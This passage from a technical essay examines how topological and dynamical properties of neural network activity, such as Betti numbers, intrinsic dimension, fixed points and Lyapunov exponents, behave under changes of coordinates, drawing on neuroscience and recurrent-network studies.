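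di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, complicate the explanation. They analysed real data and a simple model, and concluded that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds made little difference. The hexagonal firing pattern may therefore not be the whole reason why the method finds a torus.

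*Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* distinguishes structure that periodic inputs impose on a network from structure that the network generates itself. Grid cells do not simply inherit their torus from the space they map, since the floor of a box is not a torus. According to *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, the torus appears even when mice run on a wheel with their heads held still and so can move in only one dimension. The maze robot's loop is much less informative about its network, because any system that endlessly repeats a route will trace a closed curve. The loop's only notable feature is that it doesn't pinch together in the corridor.

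### Comparing networks without trusting the distances

Betti numbers can also help settle whether two networks work differently. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied networks that add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Zhong and colleagues had argued in 2023 that two transformer designs solve this task by different methods, named "Clock" and "Pizza". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the neurons that responded at the same frequency and treated each group's activity across all pairs of numbers as one manifold. In the examples they plotted, both designs gave a disc, with two principal components explaining over 99% of the variance. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side gave a torus.

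They also showed that the disc is a projection of the torus,

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄)

where the first two coordinates encode one number as a point on a circle and the last two encode the other. The projection gives the pair (a, b) the same point as (b, a). That does no harm in addition, where order doesn't matter, but it takes the Betti numbers from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 0, 0). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all the architectures use the same class of manifolds. This is true if the class allows projections. Under homeomorphisms, the two disputed designs match each other, but the network with the torus does not match them.

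Researchers can compare two networks' barcodes to get a single score for how alike the networks are. One such score, representation topology divergence, sums how much later each feature forms in one network's activity than in the combined activity of both. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, object that this sum grows with the number of inputs and the scale of the distances, and that a few unusual pairs of inputs can dominate it. Their alternative is the rank correlation between the orders in which clusters of states merge in the two networks as α grows. It always lies between −1 and 1 and does not change if every distance doubles.

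Stretching a single neuron's activity can still change the merge order, just as it changed which state was nearest to L₁ in the toy network. The score also depends only on how pieces merge, so it does not detect loops.

Beshkov counts holes without measuring distances between network states. He starts with a set of inputs whose shape is known, works out which inputs the network sends to exactly the same state, glues those inputs together and counts the holes in the result. This is feasible for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into polyhedra and applies a linear map plus a constant to each. Two inputs can therefore reach the same state only if the map flattens a polyhedron or if the images of two polyhedra overlap. For a given input in one polyhedron, a linear program can check whether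 any point in another has the same output. Beshkov proves that the overlaps alone determine the Betti numbers if each polyhedron meets the input set in a convex region.

When Beshkov applied this method, the topology of the data simplified much more gradually from layer to layer than earlier work with persistent homology had suggested. But the method needs a good estimate of the shape of the inputs, and the number of polyhedra makes it impractical to compute when the inputs have many dimensions. To save time, Beshkov skips pairs that lie far apart in the input space, so the method again uses a distance, though not one between network states.

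The same reasoning gives the loop count for the maze robot, starting from the circle of moments in one full circuit. Gluing together moments when the robot is in the same position merges its two passes through the corridor, but gluing together moments when the network is in the same state does not. Someone with only a noisy recording can't use this reasoning directly, because they again need a distance to decide which states are close enough to glue.

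### Two tori that topology cannot tell apart

Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, trained networks of 100 units to remember the orientations of two lines, shown one after the other, and to report both after a delay. A line looks the same after half a turn, so each orientation corresponds to a point on a circle, and a pair of orientations to a point on a torus. If a and b are the two angles, a network could store them in either of these ways:

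ordinary torus: ((2 + cos b) cos a, (2 + cos b) sin a, sin b)

Clifford torus: (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b)

Matching the points that have the same a and b gives a homeomorphism, so both tori have Betti numbers (1, 2, 1). Their distances differ. On this ordinary torus, varying a traces a circle whose radius lies between 1 and 3, depending on b, so the same change in the first orientation can move the state up to three times as far. On the Clifford torus the radius is always 1. (The two also differ in curvature.)

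Cueva and colleagues note that topological data analysis cannot separate the two, and they show a single persistence diagram, a plot of births against deaths, for both. Both do have the same number of lasting features. But the exact births and deaths depend on distances and would generally differ in a real calculation, so a careful reader might notice a difference between the diagrams that is not topological.

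Cueva and colleagues devised geometric tests to distinguish a Clifford torus from an ordinary one. If we fix one orientation and vary the other, the state traces a closed curve. On a Clifford torus, this curve is a circle, and the circles for different fixed values of the first orientation lie in parallel planes. These planes are perpendicular to the ones we get by fixing the second orientation. An ordinary torus lacks this arrangement. In the trained network, the angles between the two families of planes clustered around 90°, and planes within a family were nearly parallel. They obtained similar results with other activation functions, noise levels and learning algorithms.

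These tests measure angles, so an invertible linear map could tilt the planes without changing any reported orientation. The claim that the network stores the two orientations in planes at right angles therefore depends on how angles are measured. Cueva and colleagues suggest that this arrangement protects the memories from noise, and the noise gives some reason to prefer a particular way of measuring angles. In their simulations, the noise is equally strong and independent in every unit, which remains true after a rotation but not after a stretch along one direction.

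A Clifford torus also needs four dimensions, while an ordinary torus fits into three. At the end of the second delay, three principal components explained 74% of the variance in the network's activity, and four explained 93%. When Cueva and colleagues plotted only the first three, the torus seemed to pass through itself over time. The missing fourth axis would explain this false crossing.

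## Intrinsic dimension and the number of axes an activity pattern fills

A ring and a band have the same Betti numbers but different intrinsic dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a state can move while staying on the manifold. The ring has intrinsic dimension 1 because a state on it can move only along the curve, while the band has intrinsic dimension 2 because a state on it can also move sideways. More exactly, a manifold has intrinsic dimension m if a small patch around any point away from an edge is homeomorphic to an open region of m-dimensional space.

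Homeomorphisms preserve intrinsic dimension, but this isn't obvious, because other maps can change it. Interleaving the digits of two activities packs two numbers into one, but it is not continuous. In 1890 the mathematician Giuseppe Peano found a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, some of them more than once. The proof that homeomorphisms preserve dimension follows from invariance of domain, a theorem L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912. If a continuous map takes an open region of m-dimensional space into m-dimensional space and never merges two points, the image of that region is also open.

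No homeomorphism can turn an open region of three-dimensional space into a piece of a plane. If one did, placing the plane in three-dimensional space would give a continuous map from the region into that space that never merges two points. By Brouwer's theorem, the image of this map would be an open region, but a piece of a plane has no thickness. The same argument works for any two different dimensions. The proof is shorter for diffeomorphisms, because near any point they act like an invertible matrix, and only square matrices are invertible.

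### How many axes a circle can fill

The embedding dimension is the number of linear axes of state space needed to contain a manifold. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 but lies in a plane, so its embedding dimension is 2.

Noise adds a little variation along every axis, so a strict count of the axes in a recording would usually just give the number of neurons. Researchers often use the participation ratio instead, which takes account of how much the activity varies along each axis:

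PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. If D of them are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D.

Even an invertible linear map can change the participation ratio. If two neurons' activities trace the circle (cos θ, sin θ), with all angles equally common, the activities are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, so the participation ratio is 2. Doubling the second activity changes the variances to 1/2 and 2, and the participation ratio falls to 1.47.

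Bending can raise it as far as the number of neurons allows. Suppose the network has two more neurons, both silent, and we apply the nonlinear shear

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁, x₂, x₃ + x₁² − x₂², x₄ + 2x₁x₂)

whose inverse subtracts the same terms. On the circle, x₁² − x₂² equals cos 2θ and 2x₁x₂ equals sin 2θ, so the curve becomes (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). All four activities have variance 1/2 and no two are correlated, which makes the participation ratio 4. Further shears can add cos 3θ and sin 3θ, and so on, because these are also polynomials in x₁ and x₂. After k − 1 shears, the curve has k harmonics of equal size, and

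PR = (2k × 1/2)² / (2k × 1/4) = 2k

With k = 100, the curve fills 200 axes evenly, although a state on it can still only move forwards or backwards.

The maze robot's slow units make such a high participation ratio less likely. Each unit passes on about 90% of a variation that repeats once per 700-step circuit, but only about 20% of one that repeats ten times. Faster units would pass on more of the higher harmonics and could raise the participation ratio even if the robot took the same route and the activity still formed one loop.

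The participation ratio also depends on which signal a researcher analyses. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives different values for the inputs and the outputs of a network's units, except when the network is linear. If the units use tanh, the outputs are an invertible function of the inputs, so the intrinsic dimension is the same for both.

### What happens at small scales

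Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between recorded states. For the correlation dimension, we compute the fraction C(r) of pairs of states that are closer together than r. When r is small, doubling it doubles C(r) on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. In general, C(r) grows like r^D, so the dimension D is the slope of log C(r) against log r as r approaches zero.

This estimate relies on distances, but its small-scale limit survives any diffeomorphism of a closed and bounded manifold. Such a map multiplies the distance between any two states by a factor between two positive numbers, a and b. Pairs that were closer than r/b are closer than r afterwards, and pairs that are closer than r afterwards were closer than r/a before. Therefore

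C_old(r/b) ≤ C_new(r) ≤ C_old(r/a)

If C_old grows like r^D, both bounds are constants times r^D. The constants move the log-log plot up or down but leave its slope at small r unchanged.

For each state, the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or Two-NN, divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If states are spread evenly over a small D-dimensional patch, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second, so the chance that the ratio exceeds t is t^(−D). The ratio exceeds 2 for half of the states on a curve, a quarter on a surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. We can find D by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of this chance against the logarithm of t. *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex* does this for calcium recordings, after leaving out the 4%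 of points with the highest values. A diffeomorphism changes individual ratios but not their distribution in the small-scale limit, because it acts like a linear map on a tiny patch, and linear maps keep an even spread even.

Homeomorphisms that are not smooth in both directions can change the correlation dimension. Suppose states are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on one axis, and we replace each value with its cube. A cube is below r when the original value is below r^(1/3), so two randomly chosen states both end up within r of zero with probability r^(2/3). The correlation dimension falls from 1 to 2/3, although the set is still a line segment.

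Other measures of fractal dimension can rise instead. One such measure, the covering exponent, describes how fast the number of balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. It is 1 for an ordinary line segment, but for every d above 1, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, construct a set that is homeomorphic to a line segment and has covering exponent d.

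Real data never reach the small-scale limit. Sampling ten states along each direction would take 100 states on a surface but ten billion in ten dimensions, so estimators that rely on close neighbours tend to underestimate high dimensions. Noise raises the estimate at small scales because it moves states in every direction. The maze robot's noisy loop therefore has up to 1,400 dimensions, and it looks like a curve only at scales larger than the width of the tube. Which scales these are depends on the units in which we measure each neuron. The review *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* adds that the timescale of the activity and the number of recorded neurons strongly influence any measure of dimension.

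### Estimates from two dimensions to two hundred

*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator designed to handle both curvature and high dimensions. The method takes neighbourhoods of many sizes, centres each one and scales all its points to the same distance from the centre. It then compares the distances between points with those expected on a sphere. Using all the distances instead of only the smallest reduces the number of points needed. The method discards neighbourhoods whose centre of mass lies well off the manifold, which indicates strong curvature. The final estimate is the most common value among the remaining neighbourhoods. On a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, whose intrinsic dimension is 2, the method gave 2.04, while the same calculation on the whole sheet gave 2.73.

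They also trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network must respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appears. Its activity starts near zero and spreads out to a ring of end states, forming a cone. Two numbers, the time within the trial and the direction of the response, locate a state on this cone, so we would expect an intrinsic dimension of 2. The new method gave 2.35. Two-NN gave 7.03, or 2.05 after Fadanni and colleagues thinned out the points to reduce the effect of noise. Parallel analysis, which counts the principal components whose variance exceeds that in shuffled data, gave 7 because the cone bends through several axes. The participation ratio could be close to 1 in this task, since one component dominates the variance.

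Across the tasks, the participation ratio did not correlate with the new estimates. Fadanni and colleagues conclude that it measures variation across the whole manifold, while their method measures variation close to each point. A low participation ratio is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks few variables.

A benchmark from Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, shows how coordinates can affect an estimate even when the dimension itself is invariant. Its synthetic data have between 3 and 40 dimensions, mixed linearly into 96 channels. A second version passes each channel through an exponential function, which is smooth and invertible. Fadanni and colleagues obtained these estimates with their standard procedure:

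| True dimension | Linear version | After the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 5.63 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 8.87 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 16.74 | 20.7 |
| 40 | 29.41 | 17.2 |

A figure caption in the paper gives the estimates after the exponential as 13 or below, which contradicts the last two values in that column. For the 40-dimensional data, keeping the neighbourhoods that fit poorly raised the estimate from 17.2 to 48.7. In the linear version, the shortfall came from directions with very little variance, which are hard to tell from noise. When Fadanni and colleagues gave all the original dimensions equal variance, the estimates came close to the true values.

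The new method also gave high estimates, 215 and 189, for two recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse that saw 2,800 natural images. Two-NN, which tends to underestimate high dimensions, gave about 55 and 30, and the participation ratio was around 140. Fadanni and colleagues found no sign of curvature and concluded that the responses have roughly 150 dimensions.

Their results for simple gratings are harder to interpret. The mouse saw gratings drifting in 32 evenly spaced directions, and the new method gave a dimension of about 12. But direction is a single circular variable, so if the average response changes smoothly with it, the averages lie on a closed curve of dimension 1. With 11.25° between neighbouring directions, the recording may be too coarse to show that curve. The number of stimuli also limits the number of axes, since 32 average responses can fill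 at most 31. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) addresses the problem of limited sampling for the participation ratio, treating the recorded stimuli and neurons as samples from larger sets.

### The inputs limit the dimension

Even a perfect estimate may tell us more about the experiment than about the network. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, consider a network that follows

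dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t))

from a fixed starting state, where u is an input that can change over time and f is smooth. Suppose that m numbers are enough to specify which input the network receives over the whole trial. They prove that all the states the network can reach then lie on a set of at most m + 1 dimensions.

The proof labels each state with the time since the start and the m numbers that specify the input. The equation has only one solution for each input, so these m + 1 numbers determine the state. The labelled states form an (m + 1)-dimensional manifold because the solution varies smoothly with the input and the time. Removing the labels may merge states, but it is also a smooth operation, so it cannot increase the dimension as Peano's curve does.

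The number m is not the number of input lines, which Pellegrino and Chadwick call d. A constant input (cos θ, sin θ) uses two lines, but one angle specifies it, so m = 1. Morse code uses a single line, but no fixed number of parameters can specify every possible message, so m is infinite. They list four kinds of task that researchers have modelled with recurrent networks, to which the last column below adds the resulting limit:

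| Task | m | d | Limit on intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision making | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Timing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Navigation | ∞ | 2 | number of neurons |

The working-memory entry refers to the task of Cueva and colleagues, in which the two numbers are the orientations of the two lines.

The limit applies whatever the recurrent weights are, so it holds both before and after training. In the task where Fadanni and colleagues expected a dimension of 2, one angle specifies the stimulus. If we ignore noise and keep the timing and the stimulus channel fixed, m = 1 and the limit is 2. Finding about two dimensions after training is therefore not evidence that the network learned a compact representation of the task.

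The weights can limit the embedding dimension instead. Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that if the recurrent weight matrix has rank r, the activity stays mostly within r + d linear axes. If a network with r = 2 and d = 2 receives a constant input (cos θ, sin θ), its activity would trace a surface of at most two dimensions within about four axes. The random weights of the maze robot's reservoir probably don't restrict the activity in this way.

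The limit is stricter for the maze robot. Its sensor readings depend on its own movements, so we can treat the robot and its uncued network as one system with no outside input. Without noise, a fixed start leads to a single trajectory, which has at most one dimension. The same would be true of a robot that always turned left, so an intrinsic dimension of 1 cannot be what makes the network's activity represent left and right.

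In *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) gave two recurrent networks the same inputs, which were the sensor readings and movements of an agent moving at random through a square arena. They trained one network to predict the next reading and the other to reproduce the current one. Single neurons became tuned to places in the arena only in the network trained to predict. The theorem sets the same limit for both networks, so it cannot explain this difference.

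Similar doubts apply to biological recordings. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) allows that a manifold's shape may come from the circuit's own dynamics or from the variables it encodes. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) states in its title that a network can match the dimensionality of recordings without any learned structure.

We can separate the network's contribution from the experimenter's by varying more than the task requires. Pellegrino and Chadwick show that if the starting state also varies within a q-dimensional family, the limit rises to m + q + 1. Starting the maze robot from any position and heading, with the reservoir always in the same initial state, gives q = 3 and a limit of 4. If the activity still converged on the same loop from all these starts, its low dimension could no longer be a result of testing only one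 start. Noise removes the limit because no finite list of numbers specifies the noise, but the limit still holds for any one fixed sequence of random disturbances.

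## Fixed points, cycles and stability under a smooth change of coordinates

Betti numbers and intrinsic dimension describe the set of states a network visits, but not how the network moves through them. On the same ring, the activity could circulate forever, settle at one of a few resting points, or stay wherever the last input left it. To tell these cases apart, we need to know properties of the update rule and which of them depend on the coordinates.

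### Conjugacy

A conjugacy is a change of coordinates that turns the update rule of one dynamical system into that of another. If the first system follows x(n+1) = F(x(n)) and the second follows y(n+1) = G(y(n)), then an invertible map h is a conjugacy when

h(F(x)) = G(h(x))

for every state x. We can take a step with F and relabel the result, or relabel first and take a step with G, and we end up at the same place. This holds automatically when we redescribe a single network, but not when we compare two. For now, h is a diffeomorphism.

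Applying the equation k times gives

h(Fᵏ(x)) = Gᵏ(h(x))

where Fᵏ means k steps of F. If x is a fixed point of F, then G(h(x)) = h(F(x)) = h(x), so h(x) is a fixed point of G. If x returns to itself after k steps, so does h(x). It can't return any sooner, because h⁻¹ would then bring x back sooner too. Cycles therefore correspond one to one and have the same periods.

The change of coordinates h also maps each attractor's basin onto the basin of the attractor's image. The basin of an attractor is the set of states from which the activity approaches it. If Fᵏ(x) approaches an attractor as k grows, then Gᵏ(h(x)) approaches the image of that attractor because h is continuous. The converse holds because h⁻¹ is also continuous.

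For stability, we differentiate the conjugacy equation. Writing D for the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian), the chain rule gives

Dh(F(x)) DF(x) = DG(h(x)) Dh(x)

At a fixed point x*, both derivatives of h are the same matrix P. If A is the Jacobian of F at x* and B is that of G at h(x*), then

B = PAP⁻¹

The matrices A and B = PAP⁻¹ are similar. They have the same eigenvalues, because Av = λv implies B(Pv) = λPv, but the eigenvectors change from v to Pv. The same argument applies to a cycle of k steps, with Fᵏ in place of F.

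In continuous time, a system dx/dt = f(x) has the velocity Dh(x)f(x) in the new coordinates. The chain rule again gives similar Jacobians at a fixed point, as in *The Lyapunov dimension and its estimation via the Leonov method* (2016). Moriel and colleagues omit the factor Dh and write their warped systems as f(h(x)), which moves each velocity arrow without stretching or turning it. They call the resulting relation "dynamical equivalence" to distinguish it from conjugacy. Taken literally, their formula can reverse stability. If f(x) = −x and h(x) = −x, then f(h(x)) = x, and the attracting fixed point becomes repelling.

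### Growth rates over the long run

A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average exponential rate at which a small disturbance grows or shrinks along a trajectory. At a fixed point of a continuous-time system, the exponents are the real parts of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. On other trajectories, a positive exponent usually indicates chaos.

Disturbances have lengths, and lengths depend on the coordinates, so it may seem surprising that their growth rates don't. Suppose the trajectory stays in a bounded region where h multiplies the length of every small step by a factor between a and b, both positive. The growth of a disturbance over a time t can then differ between the two descriptions by a factor of at most b/a, however long t is. To get a rate, we take the logarithm and divide by t, so the two rates differ by at most

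ln(b/a) / t

which shrinks to zero. Kuznetsov, Alexeeva and Leonov (2014), in *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations*, prove this for the whole set of exponents.

Any real estimate uses a finite t, so it depends on the coordinates. If b/a is 100, two researchers following the maze robot in different coordinates could get estimates that differ by up to 0.007 per step over one circuit of 700 steps, and by up to 0.1 per step over 46 steps.

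The region also has to be bounded. If dx/dt = 1, two nearby states stay the same distance apart and the exponent is 0. With y = eˣ, the equation becomes dy/dt = y and the exponent is 1. The exponent changes because x grows without limit, and so does the factor by which eˣ stretches small distances. This is rarely a problem for networks, because neural activities usually have an upper limit, but it could arise if a researcher takes logarithms of activities close to zero.

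Topological entropy measures how quickly the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. For a resolution ε, we count the most n-step trajectories we can collect such that any two are more than ε apart at some step. The entropy is the exponential growth rate of this count with n, in the limit of small ε. On a closed and bounded set, this limit doesn't depend on the choice of distance. Because the coordinate change h is continuous, for every ε there is some δ such that states more than ε apart in the new coordinates were more than δ apart in the old ones. The new count at resolution ε therefore can't exceed the old count at resolution δ. The same argument with h⁻¹ gives the reverse bound, so the entropy is the same in both coordinates. *(Non)Invariance of dynamical quantities for orbit equivalent flows* (Gelfert and Motter, 2010) treats topological entropy as a basic invariant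 of conjugacy.

### A system with two choices

The simplest model of a choice between two options has one variable:

dx/dt = x − x³

The right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Its derivative, 1 − 3x², is the eigenvalue at each of these fixed points, and it equals −2, 1 and −2. In continuous time a negative eigenvalue means that disturbances die out. The states −1 and 1 are therefore attractors, and 0 is the unstable point between their basins. (Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, use the same cubic with its sign reversed, which makes the middle point the only stable one.)

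Now let y = eˣ. Since dy/dt = eˣ dx/dt and x = ln y, the system becomes

dy/dt = y(ln y − (ln y)³)

| | First attractor | Middle point | Second attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in x | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position in y | 0.368 | 1 | 2.718 |
| Eigenvalue in x | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Eigenvalue in y | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Distance from the middle in x | 1 | – | 1 |
| Distance from the middle in y | 0.632 | – | 1.718 |

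Differentiating the new right-hand side with respect to y gives f(x) + f′(x), where f(x) = x − x³. At a fixed point f(x) is zero, so the eigenvalue is still f′(x).

A researcher who worked in y might report that the system sits closer to one choice than to the other and is biased towards it. The distances do not justify this. In either description, any state on one side of the middle point goes to one attractor and any state on the other side goes to the other. (The equation in x also looks the same if we swap x and −x, which matters for deciding which choice is which.)

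The extra term f(x) matters away from the fixed points. At x = 0.6, the derivative is −0.08 in the original coordinates, so two states near 0.6 move slightly closer together. In the new coordinates it is 0.30, and the same two states move apart. Whether neighbouring trajectories are converging at some moment of a movement therefore depends on the coordinates, although whether they converge in the long run does not. When a paper reports the eigenvalues of a network's Jacobian at arbitrary points along a trajectory, those values depend partly on the choice of coordinates.

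Durations do not change. The state takes 1.27 units of time to get from x = 0.5 to x = 0.9, and the same time to get from y = 1.65 to y = 2.46.

### Continuous changes and rescaled clocks

If h only has to be continuous in both directions, we can no longer differentiate the conjugacy equation, and the proof about eigenvalues fails. The tent map and the logistic map, a standard pair in Bramburger, Brunton and Kutz (2021), in *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings*, show what happens. The tent map doubles the smaller of x and 1 − x, and the logistic map sends y to 4y(1 − y). Both are chaotic on the interval from 0 to 1. The conversion

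x = (2/π) arcsin √y

turns a logistic trajectory into a tent trajectory. (The paper gives the formula as a conversion from tent to logistic, but it works the other way round.)

The tent map and the logistic map each have two fixed points. The tent map's fixed point at 2/3 corresponds to the logistic map's at 3/4, and both have the eigenvalue −2. The other fixed point is 0 in both maps, but its eigenvalue is 2 for the tent map and 4 for the logistic map. These eigenvalues can differ because the conversion between the maps involves a square root, which is infinitely steep at 0, so the conversion isn't smooth there. The point is still unstable in both maps, because both eigenvalues are larger than 1 in size.

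In continuous time, a fixed point is hyperbolic if none of its eigenvalues has a real part of zero. Near such a point, the system is equivalent, up to a homeomorphism, to its linear approximation. By the theorem already cited for linear systems, the point's type under this equivalence therefore depends only on the numbers of stable (decaying) and unstable (growing) directions. *On the classification of finite-dimensional linear flows* (Berger and Wynne, 2018) gives a new proof of that theorem. In two dimensions there are only three hyperbolic types, in which both directions decay, both grow, or one does each. Smooth equivalence distinguishes infinitely many types, because the eigenvalues themselves have to match, at least up to a common change in the unit of time.

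Whether a network oscillates on its way to rest is invariant under diffeomorphisms but not under homeomorphisms. Suppose one network's activity decays straight to rest, while another's spirals in with r = r₀e⁻ᵗ and θ = θ₀ + at. If we replace the angle θ by θ + a ln r, the new angle stays constant and the spiral becomes a straight line. This change of coordinates is continuous, but it is not smooth at r = 0 because it winds round infinitely often near that point.

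A homeomorphism preserves slightly more in discrete time than in continuous time. *Topological Conjugacy of Real Projective Flows* (2013) cites a theorem of Strelcyn that in complex vector spaces, two systems are again equivalent under a homeomorphism if they have the same number of stable directions and the same number of unstable ones, but this is not enough in real vector spaces. For example, x decays to zero under both x → x/2 and x → −x/2, but under the second rule it changes sign at every step, and no continuous relabelling of the line can remove that alternation.

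We can also ignore how fast a system moves along its trajectories. Two continuous-time systems are orbit equivalent if h maps the trajectories of one onto those of the other in the same direction, even if the speed differs and varies along the way. An observer who knows the order of the states but not their timing knows a system up to orbit equivalence. Orbit equivalence doesn't preserve periods, so a cycle that takes 700 units of time can be equivalent to one that takes 7. It doesn't preserve eigenvalues either. If we divide the velocity at each state x by a positive number r(x), every eigenvalue at a fixed point x* is divided by r(x*). In the two-choice system, we could give one attractor an eigenvalue of −2 and the other −0.2, so we could no longer say that the two choices are equally stable.

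Gelfert and Motter show that, under suitable conditions, the Lyapunov exponents are divided by the average of r along the trajectory, which does not change their signs. They wrote partly in response to a dispute in general relativity, which has no absolute clock. Changes of space and time coordinates common in cosmology had turned positive exponents into zeros, and many physicists concluded that the exponents were useless for detecting chaos. Neuroscientists do have a clock, so they have little reason to allow such changes of time unless they are comparing animals or networks that do the same task at different speeds.

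The last column of the table allows both a smooth h and a varying pace. "Lost" again means that at least one allowed change alters the property.

| Property | Smooth h | Continuous h | Smooth h, time rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed points and cycles | kept | kept | kept |
| Basins of attraction | kept | kept | kept |
| Numbers of stable and unstable directions at a hyperbolic fixed point | kept | kept | kept |
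| Periods of cycles | kept | kept | lost |
| Topological entropy (on a closed, bounded set) | kept | kept | lost |
| Eigenvalues at fixed points | kept | lost | lost |
| Lyapunov exponents (on a bounded set, with bounded derivatives) | kept | lost | lost |
| Speed, eigenvectors, angles, curvature | lost | lost | lost |

### Familiar measures that depend on the coordinates

The last row of the table lists several quantities that researchers often compute. Speed is the length of the velocity vector, and it changes whenever h stretches space. In the two-choice system, the states x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 move at the same speed, 0.375, but in the y coordinates their speeds are 0.62 and 0.23.

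This affects a common way of analysing trained networks, which is to look for regions where the state moves slowly. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, for instance, simulate a network without input and keep the parts of the trajectories whose speed falls below a threshold. A speed of exactly zero is a fixed point in any coordinates. A minimum at which the speed is merely low is another matter. The system

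dx/dt = x² + 0.01

has no fixed point, but it is slowest at x = 0, and an algorithm that minimises speed would stop there. With y = eˣ, the slowest state is at x = −0.005, which hardly matters. But with y = 10 arctan(10x), the equation becomes dy/dt = 1, and there is no slow point at all. This isn't a peculiarity of the example. By a theorem in Tan and colleagues, a differentiable change of coordinates near any state that is not a fixed point can make all the trajectories there straight, parallel and equally fast.

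The delay that the slow point causes, however, does not depend on the coordinates. The state takes 29.4 units of time to get from x = −1 to x = 1, and just as long to get between the corresponding values of y. A researcher who wants a coordinate-independent result can report how long the network takes to pass between two states identified without using the coordinates, for example by the stimuli that produced them.

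The same theorem shows that the curvature of trajectories depends on the coordinates. Even a linear map can change it. Doubling one axis, for example, turns a circle of curvature 1 into an ellipse whose curvature varies between 0.25 and 2. A claim that a network "straightens" its trajectories therefore needs a reason to prefer the coordinates in which they are straight.

A change of coordinates multiplies the eigenvectors at a fixed point by the matrix P, which can change the angles between them. For example, eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we double the second activity, they point along (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the lines through them meet at about 53°. When eigenvectors are not at right angles, a disturbance can grow for a while before it decays. If the eigenvalues are real, the same disturbance shrinks from the start in coordinates that use the eigenvectors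 as axes. *Comparison of covariant and orthogonal Lyapunov vectors* (2010) discusses the analogous directions along a moving trajectory, where disturbances in each direction grow or shrink at a rate set by that direction's exponent. It argues that the angles between these directions should change with the coordinates, and that only whether an angle is zero should be preserved.

Invariants can be harder to measure than coordinate-dependent quantities. Moriel and colleagues tested their classifier against simpler methods that distinguish a fixed point from a cycle. One method, which looks for critical points in the velocity field, was nearly perfect on clean data, but its accuracy on a standard oscillator dropped to 56% after they added moderate noise. The accuracy of a method based on the Lyapunov exponent fell from 89% to 70%. A coordinate-dependent measure that holds up under noise may well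 be more useful in practice, as long as researchers don't treat it as a property of the network alone.

### Networks with inputs

Two networks that receive inputs are conjugate if a single map h satisfies

h(F(x, u)) = G(h(x), u)

for every state x and every input u. If we let h depend on the input, the definition becomes far too weak. Take a network with one unit that follows

F(x, u) = x/2 + u/2

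where u is 1 for "left" and −1 for "right". If the input stays constant, the state settles at 1 or at −1. A second network follows G(y, u) = y/2 and ignores its input. For each value of u, the map y = x − u converts the first rule into the second, since x/2 + u/2 − u = (x − u)/2. With a different h for each input, we could therefore "prove" that a network that follows instructions is equivalent to one that ignores them. No single h can do this. It would have to satisfy h(x/2 + 1/2) = h(x)/2 and also h(x/2 − 1/2) = h(x)/2, and would then give two different states the same label.

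Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) impose a condition of this kind in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, where they train one network to imitate many others. Each imitation must use one fixed map between states for all input sequences. They do not require the map to be invertible, so it may merge states and may not be a conjugacy.

For the maze robot, the outputs of the two networks must also match, because steering determines what the sensors register next. If r is the readout of the first network and s that of the second, we need s(h(x)) = r(x) for every state x. If we then put the second network into the same robot at the same place and start it in state h(x) instead of x, it receives the same sensor readings, steers the same way and moves to the relabelled version of the first network's next state. This repeats at every later step, so the robot follows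 the same path with either network.

### One cycle in the maze

In the abstract of their maze study, Chaix-Eichel and colleagues call left and right "the two attractors", but in the discussion they describe the uncued model as trapped inside a single attractor. A smooth change of coordinates cannot change the number of attractors, so at most one of these descriptions can be correct for the robot and its uncued network taken as one system.

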